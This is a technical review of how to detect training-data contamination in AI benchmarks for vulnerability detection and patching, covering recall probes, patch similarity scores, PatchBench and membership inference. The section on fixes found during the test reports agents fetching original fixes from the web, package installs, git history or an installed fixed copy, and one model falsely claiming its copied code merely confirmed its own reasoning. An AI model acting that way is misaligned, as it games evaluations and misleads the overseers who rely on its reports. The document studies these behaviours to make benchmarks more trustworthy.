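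Evertz and colleagues concluded, partly from their Common Crawl search, that there was strong evidence against leakage, but the probe alone can't support that conclusion. Half of the probe asked for commit messages, which a corpus of source files such as The Stack v2 mostly lacks, so a model could have been trained on the code and still fail that half. The experiment also didn't include any text that the models were known to have memorized, so it can't rule out that a faulty scoring script produced the zeros.

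The sample size matters too. With no matches in 100 attempts, the highest true match rate p that fits the result at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

PrimeVul draws on 6,827 fix commits, and 3% of those is about 200. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts. Pooling results from the seven models does not lower the limit for any one of them, because each had different training data.

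This limit applies to recitation, and exposure could be far more common. If e is the share of test items in the training data and s is the share of those items that the model recites when prompted, the probe measures e × s. If the model recites one in ten of the functions it was trained on, the result is consistent with training on 30% of the test set. If it recites one in fifty, the result is consistent with training on the whole test set.

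Some evidence suggests that s can be very low. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) reports on small models fine-tuned on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A detector that looks for near-identical answers across repeated samples did no better than chance, even for a 410-million-parameter model at the heaviest contamination level. Methods based on the models' probabilities did detect the contamination. A model can also gain from exposure without being able to recite the code. It could retain the fact that `_keyify` once lacked an escape, and so recognise the vulnerable version.

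### Controls for both kinds of error

A tester needs fresh code, published after the training cutoff, to measure how often the model completes text it can't have memorized. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured this for seven open-weight models on mathematics problems. The fresh problems came from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, although three of the models may have seen the 2025 problems.

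When given 40% or 60% of a fresh problem, the models never completed it exactly. When given 80%, they did so 8.6% of the time, and 6.2% of the time on the 2026 problems, which are newer than every model. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. An approximate score wrongly flagged 2.1% of the fresh problems even at 60%.

Functions also have predictable endings, such as code that frees memory and returns an error value. Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of each item and leaving at least 15 words to complete. Both limits are sensible starting points for code, though nobody has shown that they suit it.

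Anand also compared each model with models from other families, counting a completion as memorized only if the others mostly failed on the same item. This removed most flags for six of the seven models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was still flagged on 11.4% of the older MATH-500 problems. The method is riskier for public CVE fixes because different companies train their models on many of the same GitHub projects. If all the models have memorized a function, their completions will be classed as predictable rather than memorized.

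A tester can check that the probe detects memorized text at all by including widely copied text, such as the GPL licence or the fast inverse square root function from *Quake III*. If a model fails to reproduce these, the problem is probably in the prompt or the scoring. But success on text with thousands of copies online is weak evidence that the probe would detect memorization of an ordinary function in PrimeVul. Functions that other projects have copied from the test set's own repositories would be a closer match.

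A better check is possible for a model with an open training corpus, such as StarCoder2. The tester could run the probe on functions from the corpus and use the share recited as an estimate of s for that model. Anand tried something similar with Olmo 3, using its predecessor's training corpus and a public web corpus as stand-ins. The probe flagged 1 of 28 problems with text in the web corpus and 16 of 163 problems with no match in either corpus. This gives no evidence that the probe detects exposure, although the stand-in corpora make the test a rough one.

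Later training can also hide recall. Anand cites an earlier study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from that model, had at most 3.4% flagged after the comparison with other families. It may still benefit from having seen the problems while no longer being able to recite them, but Anand did not test this.

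### Signals on SWE-bench Verified

Recall probes have been more successful on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model must change the code to resolve a GitHub issue. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) compared results on these tasks with results on similar ones that had circulated less.

In one probe, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic received only the project's name and the issue, and had to name the file to change. In another, eight models received the issue and the file with the relevant functions removed, and had to write the missing functions. Liang and colleagues scored the functions they wrote by 5-gram overlap with the developers' fixed code. The table shows the highest-scoring model on each probe.

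| Tasks | o3: correct file | o3: correct file, no path in the issue | Claude 4 Opus: 5-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

The overlap results are more convincing than the file-naming results. Naming a file may only require familiarity with a project's layout. When issues from other projects gave no path, o3 still named the right file for almost half of them. Long runs of code are harder to infer, and Claude 4 Opus had about twice as much overlap on Verified as on newer issues from the same projects. Differences in difficulty could explain some of that gap. For example, OpenAI had experts remove unclear tasks when it created Verified, which could have made the remaining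 tasks easier.

Liang and colleagues also measured whether the output was closer to the fixed or the buggy version:

Δ5 = 5-gram overlap with the fixed code − 5-gram overlap with the buggy code

Δ5 is useful for vulnerable–patched pairs because an ordinary similarity score can be high for both versions. If a model reproduces the patched `_keyify`, all nine five-word runs in its output (ignoring punctuation) are in the patched version and none are in the vulnerable one, so Δ5 is 100 percentage points. Reproducing the vulnerable version gives −100. In a long function with a one-line fix, Δ5 would be close to zero whichever version the model reproduced.

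On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's output was about 6 points closer to the fixed code. On the newer issues, the output of six of the eight models was closer to the buggy code, as expected if the models had been trained on the old version but not the fix. The prompt included the issue, so a model could also have produced code closer to the fix by solving the problem.

A third probe gave the models the lines just before each change and checked whether they wrote the changed lines exactly. The share of tasks with at least one exact match ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Liang and colleagues report this probe only for SWE-bench Verified, so its false-positive rate is unknown, and a one-line change can be easy to guess. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o matched in 18.2% of tasks but matched nothing in PrimeVul. Since the model version is the same, the difference must come from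 the material or the probe. Verified is much more widely discussed than PrimeVul, and a few changed lines are easier to produce than half a function.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests as well as contamination. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to extract details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after every response. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier and produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

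GPT-5 had the answers in front of it and could have leaked them through its hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. It did not publish the share of tasks affected, which rules out a direct comparison with the zero in 100 on PrimeVul. The same probe found fewer and milder cases on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and no complete fixes. (OpenAI recommended that benchmark as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation because about 30% of its tasks are broken.)

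### Asking for the CVE, the file or the fix

A tester can also ask the model about a function instead of asking it to recite the code. The tester provides the bare function, without the project's name or any comment that mentions the flaw, and asks for the project, the file, the CVE number and the fix. A model could produce some of these answers more easily than others without having memorized anything.

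| Answer requested | How a model could get it without memorization | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Project or file | Recognising naming habits or library calls | Exposure to the project's code |
| CVE number | Guessing among the project's known CVEs | Label exposure |
| Fix | Finding the flaw and repairing it | Little, unless it includes arbitrary details |

The CVE number is the most informative because a model can't work out "2017-16876" by reasoning about `_keyify`. A similar test exists for hacking competitions, where the solution to each challenge is a secret string called a flag. *Reveree* (2026) describes giving models only the challenge descriptions, without the files needed to solve them, and asking for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a public competition for students. The reported percentages fit a set of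 27 challenges, so this was probably two flags. On NYU-CTF, another collection of challenges, no model gave a complete flag.

Models sometimes name a CVE without being asked. *RustMizan* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42 publicly known flaws in Rust programs. One model recalled CVE identifiers in its reasoning, but the overall scores showed no clear sign of contamination. Recognising a few flaws may barely change the average score, and a model can recognise a flaw without mentioning it.

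A CVE number in an answer is evidence of recall only if it is correct. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and 100 invented ones and asked for the advisories. It wrote a believable advisory for 96% of the real numbers and 97% of the invented ones. For the real numbers, 95% of the descriptions were completely different from the true ones. When they instead supplied real advisories and asked for the numbers, ChatGPT gave the correct number for 94%. A tester who had only asked for advisories would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about these CVEs.

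Testers should therefore ask in both directions and include functions with no known flaw to see how often the model assigns them a CVE number. They should also keep suggestions out of the prompt. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) reports that models asked about one CVE but given information about another often accepted the wrong information and reasoned from it.

The project's name is a strong hint. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), AI agents searched for 20 known flaws in the rules that govern what a product's users may do. They succeeded in 51 of 240 attempts when the product was anonymous and 98 of 240 when they could see its name. With the name visible, they also drew on knowledge of the specific flaw more often. But 17 of the attempts that succeeded without the name failed with it, so the hint sometimes misled them. Knowing a product also helps in legitimate ways,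 such as understanding its features, so not all of the increase is memorization. To reduce such hints, *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out CVE labels and gave each workspace a random name.

A recall probe should give the model the same identifying details as the vulnerability test. If only the probe names the project, it may reveal knowledge that the model would not use in the test. The tester should also run the probe on both versions of each function. A model that answers "CVE-2017-16876" for both the vulnerable and the patched `_keyify` has recognised the function but not which version it was given. If it then calls both versions vulnerable, it is credited with a correct answer on a test that includes only vulnerable functions, but gets no credit on a test that requires correct verdicts for both versions.

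## Recognising a remembered fix in a generated patch

Testers can compare the patch from a repair test with the fix that the project's developers published. A detection test does not allow this because it yields only a verdict, "vulnerable" or "safe", which looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Completion probes also compare output with an original, but they ask the model to reproduce it. Because a repair test asks the model to fix the code, a copied fix would show memory affecting the test itself. However, many security fixes are short and obvious, so two programmers may independently write the same one.

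*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents' patches resemble the developers' fixes. It then introduces a benchmark, PatchBench, on which a remembered fix should be of little use. The agents are language models that read and edit files and run commands through a framework such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 repair tasks made from CVEs in C and C++ projects, and later gained 100 more from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-hunting service. Each task gives the agent the vulnerable repository, an input that crashes the program, and the report of a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory accesses while a program runs. A patch passes if the program compiles and the crashing input no longer sets off the sanitizer. In 2025 the best agent passed 34% of the original 200 tasks. When Shen and colleagues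 ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on all 300, it passed 97.3%, and they wanted to know whether remembering the public fixes had helped.

### How DiffBLEU compares two patches

Plain text comparison misses copies with small changes. In one SEC-bench task on openexr, an image library, Codex added the same check in the same place as the developers had, but with a new comment, a different error message and an extra change to a loop.

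Comparing whole functions makes different patches look alike because they share the unchanged code. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) used CodeBLEU, a common similarity score for code, to compare 111 patched functions with the developers' versions. The average score was 0.873 for patches that passed the tests and 0.878 for those that failed.

Shen and colleagues adapted CodeBLEU to look mainly at the changed lines. Their score, DiffBLEU, runs from 0 to 1:

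DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × weighted BLEU + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

- BLEU measures how many of the agent's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the developers' patch. It keeps added and removed lines apart, drops comments, and replaces literal values such as numbers and strings with placeholders.
- Weighted BLEU does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `return`.
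- The syntax match compares the structure of the code that controls whether the changed lines run.
- The data-flow match compares where the variables in the patch get their values and which statements depend on them.

Suppose that the developers and an agent each add one line:

```c
if (n > max) return 0;                           // developers
if (n >= max) return 0;  /* reject long input */ // agent
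```

Without the comments, each line has nine tokens, and the two differ only in the comparison sign. The agent's line shares 8 of its 9 single tokens with the developers' line, 6 of its 8 pairs, 4 of its 7 triples and 2 of its 6 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

BLEU = (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.60

If keywords count five times as much as other single tokens, weighted BLEU is about 0.61. If the syntax and data flow match completely, the total is:

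0.3 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.76

Shen and colleagues classify a patch as memorised when it scores above 0.75, so they would classify this one as memorised. But the two lines behave differently when `n` equals `max`, and anyone who knew that `n` could grow too large might have written either. The placeholders make such false matches more likely because they hide differences between numbers, as they do in a normalised corpus search.

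The threshold of 0.75 was set using human judgments. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote patches for 100 vulnerabilities from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible C and C++ flaws. Three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' fix in control flow, use of variables and error handling. In a second sample of 100, every patch above the threshold was judged similar by most of the researchers, as were 1.1% of the patches below it. That percentage implies one missed patch among roughly 90, so the absence of false positives rests on only about ten patches above the threshold.

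The larger limitation is that the researchers judged how similar the patches were without establishing whether Kimi K2.6 had remembered any of the fixes. The validation therefore supports DiffBLEU as a measure of similarity but provides no evidence about what caused it.

### One agent patch in four

Shen and colleagues ran three models on SEC-bench, each with and without an agent framework. The table shows the share of patches that scored above 0.75.

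| Model | Model alone | As an agent | Agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

The average is 11% for the models alone and 25% for the agents. A model working alone received the function or structure that the developers had changed, so it knew where to patch, but it could not see the rest of the repository or test its work. An agent had to find where to patch, but it could read, compile and run everything.

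Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model produce what it has memorized, but context would also make patches more similar if the model had memorized nothing. An agent that reads the neighbouring functions can see how the project names things and reports errors, and a sensible programmer would follow those conventions.

The sanitizer report also directs everyone to the same functions. It lists the functions active when the program crashed, and the developers' fix is in one of them in 208 of the 300 tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on that list in 81% of its patches. If the natural repair is a bounds check, the agent and the developers will often write nearly the same line.

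The 25% therefore needs a baseline, the rate at which the same agents match fixes published after their training cutoff, which they cannot have memorized. Shen and colleagues do not supply one. Suppose that memory produces the fix in a share m of the old tasks, and that patches for the remaining tasks match by chance at the baseline rate b. The observed rate r is then m + (1 − m)b, which gives:

m = (r − b) / (1 − b)

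If r is 25%, the share due to memory would be 17% with a baseline of 10%, 6% with a baseline of 20%, and zero with a baseline of 25%. The newer fixes would need to be similar to the old ones in length and kind, because one-line checks match by chance far more often than long repairs.

Lee and colleagues compared pass rates on tasks from before and after the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and found no significant difference. But they did not compare similarity, and with 15 tasks on each side, one task changes the pass rate by almost 7 percentage points.

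The choice of measure matters too. *AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found almost no copying on the same 300 tasks. Its agent, running GPT-5.2, submitted 298 patches. None was identical to the developers' fix, and only two reached a line similarity of 0.70.

Fu and colleagues calculated the Jaccard similarity of whole changed lines, so the comparison sign in the example above would alone lower the score from 1 to 0. Their agent's successful patches edited a median of 32 lines, and a patch of that length containing a ten-line fix word for word would score only about 0.3. The two studies also differed in model and agent, so they do not contradict each other, but the 25% clearly depends on how strict the measure is.

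### Details that only a copy would contain

A match is much harder to explain by chance when the matching text cannot be derived from the bug, such as a CVE number, the exact wording of a comment or a spelling mistake.

In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) used such details to look for remembered fixes on a leaderboard run by the software security company Endor Labs. In a task from Plone, a Python content management system, a model reproduced the original fix's security comments, which were not in the task description. Other patches included long comments copied verbatim, or CVE numbers that nobody had given the agent. Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of cheating and attributed 137 of them to recall from training.

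This is a vendor's account of its own benchmark, and it gives no error rate for the classification. The individual examples are still better evidence of memory than a high DiffBLEU score. The review's effect on the leaderboard is less clear, because Endor Labs had also changed how it calculates the security score. That score fell from 23.5% to 14.5% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 after the review, and the drop reflects both changes.

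Copied details can only give a minimum count of remembered fixes, because a model may remember what to change and write its own comment, or none. Using both methods would help, because DiffBLEU could pick out the close matches and a reader could check those for details that the agent had no other way of knowing.

### Moving old flaws into newer code

PatchBench tries to prevent copying instead of detecting it. Shen and colleagues took old vulnerabilities from ARVO and altered each one in four steps.

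1. They reversed the developers' patch, which gave a change that puts the flaw back.
2. They searched the project's history for the newest version in which that change still worked. The program had to compile, the old input had to cause the same sanitizer error, and the original fix had to stop it.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, so that the original patch no longer fitted. They renamed variables, recast loops, swapped operands and blocks, inserted distracting code, and sometimes moved a condition into a new function.
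4. They prepared a matching reference patch by hand and removed any edits unrelated to the flaw.

The last step also exposed bad historical fixes. In a task from the graphics library Skia, the recorded "fix" only changed how the testing tool interpreted its input, which stopped the crash without repairing anything. Shen and colleagues discarded such tasks, and the finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects.

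On PatchBench, the share of patches scoring above 0.75 was 0.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These low shares may not be due to the countermeasures alone, because the tasks also differ from those in SEC-bench. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, so that agents could not just patch the place where the program crashed. About 40% of the patches scored exactly 0 because they changed different places from the reference, and a patch in the wrong place will not match the reference even if the agent remembers the fix.

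The fall from 25% to about 1% may come partly from moving and rewriting the code and partly from choosing flaws that agents tend to patch elsewhere. Measuring how much each contributes would require running the same agents on the same 213 flaws in their original code.

The alterations also do not help against a model that has memorised what was wrong, if it patches the flaw without reproducing the original fix word for word. They mainly stop a model from copying the text of that fix.

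### Stricter validation is a separate effect

PatchBench's most prominent number, an inflation of 1.83 times, is about validation and not about memory. Shen and colleagues scored the same patches in two ways. On average over 11 agents, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crashing input, but only 45.3% passed the full validation:

83.1 / 45.3 ≈ 1.83

The full validation uses fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. A patch must stop the program from crashing on all the related crash inputs that the fuzzers found. On harmless inputs, it must produce the same results as the reference patch without causing new sanitizer errors. It must also pass the project's own tests.

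An agent's patch for CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, passed a test with a single input without fixing the bug. The compiler packed the arguments of some function calls wrongly, and the program crashed later when it read them. The developers corrected the packing, but the agent added a check where the crash occurred, which blocked that one input and left the arguments wrong. The agent's patch looks nothing like the developers' fix, so this false pass did not come from copying. But a correctly remembered fix would pass even the strictest validation, so better tests do not remove contamination.

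*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports a similar gap with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. On 112 historical bugs, Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%.

A comparison with PatchBench suggests that memory did not produce the high pass rate on SEC-bench. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, although the share of its patches resembling the reference fell from 22% to zero. The tasks differ and both rates are close to the maximum, so the comparison could miss a small benefit from memory, but this agent evidently does not need the developers' fix to stop a single crash.

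### Fixes found during the test

An agent can also produce the historical fix by finding it during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, calls this solution contamination. Using flaws newer than the model does not prevent it. The resulting patch may be identical to a remembered one, so evaluators can tell the two apart only by checking the log of the agent's commands.

The most direct way for an agent to get the original fix is from the web. Le and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to repair a Go package called xz. Its first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the original fix. Turning off the search tool does not prevent this, because an agent with a command line can download the page itself. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o3 used package managers to install a newer version of a library and then read the corrected source. CAISI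 found that models looked up newer code in at least 0.1% of its logged runs on SWE-bench Verified, so this was rare among the models it tested.

A model can also find a fix in the repository's history if the copy of the project at its vulnerable version still contains later commits. The public version of SWE-bench Pro had this fault. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the later commits lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.45% to 50.58%, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by 3 to 4 points. Other models' scores hardly changed, so the leak distorted the ranking as well as the scores. Evaluators cannot measure the effect of remembered fixes in this way, because they cannot remove a model's memory and rerun the test.

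Earlier commits can also reveal the fix. Le and colleagues describe a flaw that had returned after an earlier repair in bluemonday, a Go library that sanitises HTML. The agent searched the history for the earlier issue and found a commit with the change it needed. PatchBench's transplanted flaws have this weakness by design, because the newer version of the project usually comes after the original fix and so has that fix in its history. Deleting only the commits made after that version would not remove the fix.

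Deleting the whole history closes both gaps, but it also removes information that a real engineer would have. Fu and colleagues' agent studies the commits before the vulnerable version. Without that information, its success rate on the 200 CVE tasks fell only slightly, from 75% to 73%.

The model may also find the fix in the test environment. Compagna describes a task from Mako, a Python template library, in which Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the corrected library and reproduced its code character for character. The model wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already reasoned out, but the log contained no such reasoning. In an early version of Le and colleagues' setup, the agent could open the folder that held the developers' patch.

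| Source of the fix | Sign in the agent's log | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or newer release | Web search, download or package installation | Install what the task needs, then cut off the network |
| Repository history | `git log` or `git show` | Delete the history and save the vulnerable code as a single new commit |
| Fixed copy or answer file | Reading an installed package or the test's own files | Search the environment for the fixed lines, and keep answers in a separate container |
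| Training data | No command; sometimes a copied comment or CVE number | Use fixes made after the training cutoff; altered code helps only in part |

Testers should close all of these routes before the run and still read the logs afterwards. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that a failed replay of a known exploit proves only that one route is closed.

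Shen and colleagues disabled web search and browsing for PatchBench, but they do not report deleting repository history or cutting off the network. In their SEC-bench study, which compared agents with models working alone, only the agents could explore the repositories. Some of the difference between 11% and 25% could therefore come from fixes that agents found in the history. Searching the logs of the flagged patches for history commands and downloads would show whether that happened.

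## Measuring how probable the model finds the code

Completion probes and generated patches reveal memorization only when the model writes out the code it remembers. A likelihood probe can detect weaker memorization. The tester runs a complete function through the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token. Code from the training data tends to get higher probabilities, but so does ordinary code, so the probabilities are hard to interpret without a good comparison.

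### From token probabilities to a score

Suppose two models process the vulnerable `_keyify` from Mistune. Model A was never trained on it, and Model B has memorized it. The probabilities here are invented, and the division into tokens is simplified.

| Token | Probability, Model A | Probability, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| `_keyify` | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| `(key` | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| `):` | 0.9 | 0.9 |
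| `return` | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| `_key_pattern` | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| `.sub` | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| `(' ',` | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| `key` | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| `.lower())` | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token averages the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign:

NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

It is 0.91 for Model A and 0.34 for Model B. A value of 0 would mean that the model was certain of every token. Perplexity puts the same measurement on another scale:

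perplexity = e^NLL

Model A's perplexity is 2.48, which means its average uncertainty per token was about that of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is 1.41.

Min-K% looks only at the least probable tokens. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few surprises, which training on that text would have removed. The score is the average of ln p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and a score closer to zero suggests that the model was trained on the text. With K = 20, the two lowest of the ten tokens count:

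Model A: (ln 0.05 + ln 0.1) / 2 = −2.65

Model B: (ln 0.6 + ln 0.6) / 2 = −0.51

N-gram accuracy is the share of starting points from which the model, given the code up to that point, writes all of the next n tokens correctly. `_keyify` has six starting points for runs of five tokens. Model B gets all six right because it gives every correct token a probability above 0.5, so no other token can be more probable. Model A gets none right if it gives other names a higher probability than `_keyify` and `_key_pattern`, since every run of five contains at least one of them.

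### Predictable code and remembered code

Using such scores to decide whether a text was in the training data is called membership inference. Results from real models are much less clear than the invented ones. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two reasons: a text that appears only once in training leaves little trace, and unseen text shares many phrases with the training data. For example, any code model will assign a high probability to `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`, whichever file it comes from.

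*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested these scores on 9,600 functions. Half came from public training corpora, and half from code written after the start of 2024, too late for the eight tested models to have trained on it. The paper reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen function gets a more "seen-looking" score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Python, the AUC for perplexity averaged 0.61, and Min-K% did about the same. On C++, the language of many vulnerability datasets, perplexity reached only 0.54 with StarCoder2 7B.

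An AUC of 0.61 is too low for judging single functions. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen Python functions, perplexity correctly flagged only 10.6% of the seen ones. Li and colleagues suggest that Min-K% does no better because newly declared variable names are improbable in both seen and unseen code. Perplexity worked best on the two CodeLlama models, although no public document shows that they were trained on the "seen" corpora. The score may therefore reflect something other than membership.

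A high perplexity can't rule out exposure either. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, reports perplexities from 3.5 to 32.7 for its code on two models and concludes that the risk of leakage is low. But it doesn't report the models' perplexity on similar code they had never seen, so readers can't tell whether 3.5 is high or low.

More elaborate methods combine perplexity with other signals. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DetectLeak, which relies on perplexity alone, was right only 40–50% of the time. The paper's own classifier also considers how closely the generated code resembles the reference solution and whether it passes the tests. It identified more than 65% of 108 programming problems known to be in StarCoder's training data. However, the classifier was trained to recognize leakage using a model fine-tuned on the benchmark,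 and fine-tuning probably leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. Because it treats passing the tests as a sign of leakage, it could also flag problems that a model solved without having memorized them.

### Comparing with code written after the cutoff

As with completion probes, the tester should compare the test functions with similar functions written after the model's training cutoff. If the model finds the old functions more probable, it may have been trained on them. But newer code also uses newer libraries and names, and it may come from less conventional projects, which would make it harder to predict even if the model had never seen the old functions.

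Li and colleagues show how large this effect can be by keeping the same models and seen functions and replacing only the unseen functions with more recent ones.

| Unseen functions from | AUC, perplexity | AUC, Min-K% (K = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| The original set, after the start of 2024 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| Mid to late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.613 |
| January to July 2026 | 0.738 | 0.737 |

None of the three unseen sets should have been in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the rise. The newer code was less familiar to the models. A tester who compares an old benchmark with this year's code could therefore find a convincing "membership signal" that comes entirely from the age of the code.

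Studies of ordinary text had already found this problem. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) concludes that Min-K% had been detecting differences in time period rather than membership in the training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that a method can separate "seen" from "unseen" text by its apparent date without querying the model.

Testers can use the same method as a control by training a simple classifier on word counts to tell the old functions from the new ones, without using the language model. If it succeeds, the two sets differ in ways that could also explain the gap in NLL. *SoK* (2024) applied such a classifier to six datasets from the membership literature and found strong differences in all of them. It recommends splitting the data at random before training, so that seen and unseen texts differ only by chance. Only a model's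 developer can do that, and only for fixes not already in the corpus. Everyone else has to match the two sets as closely as possible by project, language, length and type of function, and run the word-count control.

### The 2024 study of bug benchmarks

Ramos and colleagues, whose repository search was described earlier, also measured NLL and 5-gram accuracy. They tested nine open models on the corrected files from five bug benchmarks and on files from new GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs first released in 2014, with the new Java repositories.

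| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new Java | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

The NLL values can be meaningfully compared only between columns, because models that divide code into different tokens have values on different scales. The models exactly completed between 38% and 50% of the five-token runs in the new Java files, which shows how predictable ordinary code is.

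There is strong evidence of contamination in CodeGen. Its NLL on Defects4J was less than a fifth of its NLL on the new code, and it reproduced part of one fix word for word, including the comment "assume 3 matches". Differences in style are unlikely to explain that.

Ramos and colleagues found limited signs of memorization in Llama 3.1, which they attribute to its much larger training set. They note that the 70B model's NLL was only 1.27 times higher on GitBug-Java, a benchmark of recent bugs, than on Defects4J. But it was 1.9 times higher on the new repositories, so the conclusion depends on which comparison is more reliable. GitBug-Java may have been partly in the training data, and the new repositories may be unusual in style, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge.

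StarCoder2's training corpus, The Stack v2, contains 80% of the repositories in Defects4J, but the model's 5-gram accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher on Defects4J than on new code. The gap can therefore be small even when the training corpus contains most of a benchmark's projects.

None of the five benchmarks is a vulnerability dataset, and the only one in C++ had no new C++ code for comparison. Exposure may also be lower for vulnerability data, since *VulKey* (2026) searched StarCoder's corpus for 435 PrimeVul test samples and found only 13. Scoring whole files is a further problem because a buggy file and its corrected version are nearly identical, so a model trained only on the buggy one would also assign the corrected one a high probability.

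### Which version of a pair is more probable

Testers can avoid some of these problems by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the vulnerable and patched versions of the same function. Both come from the same project and share most of their code, so the effects of subject and style largely cancel out. If the model assigns a higher probability to the patched version, it may have been trained on the fix.

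A patched version also has more chances to enter a training corpus, because it stays in the project's main branch and in most later copies. A model may therefore have been trained on the patched `_keyify` many times and on the vulnerable one rarely or never.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested whether such exposure affects the comparison. They took 16,899 one-statement Java bugs with their fixes, and used a compressed index of The Stack v2 to check which versions it contains. Then they compared the probabilities of the buggy and fixed statements, given the lines before them. These are the results for StarCoder2 7B:

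| Version found in the corpus | Share of pairs | Fix has lower perplexity | Fix has the higher minimum token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 78% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% |

Fixes were twice as likely as bugs to be the only version in the corpus. Bugs that appeared without their fixes had lasted longest, an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,373 for bugs whose fix appeared alone.

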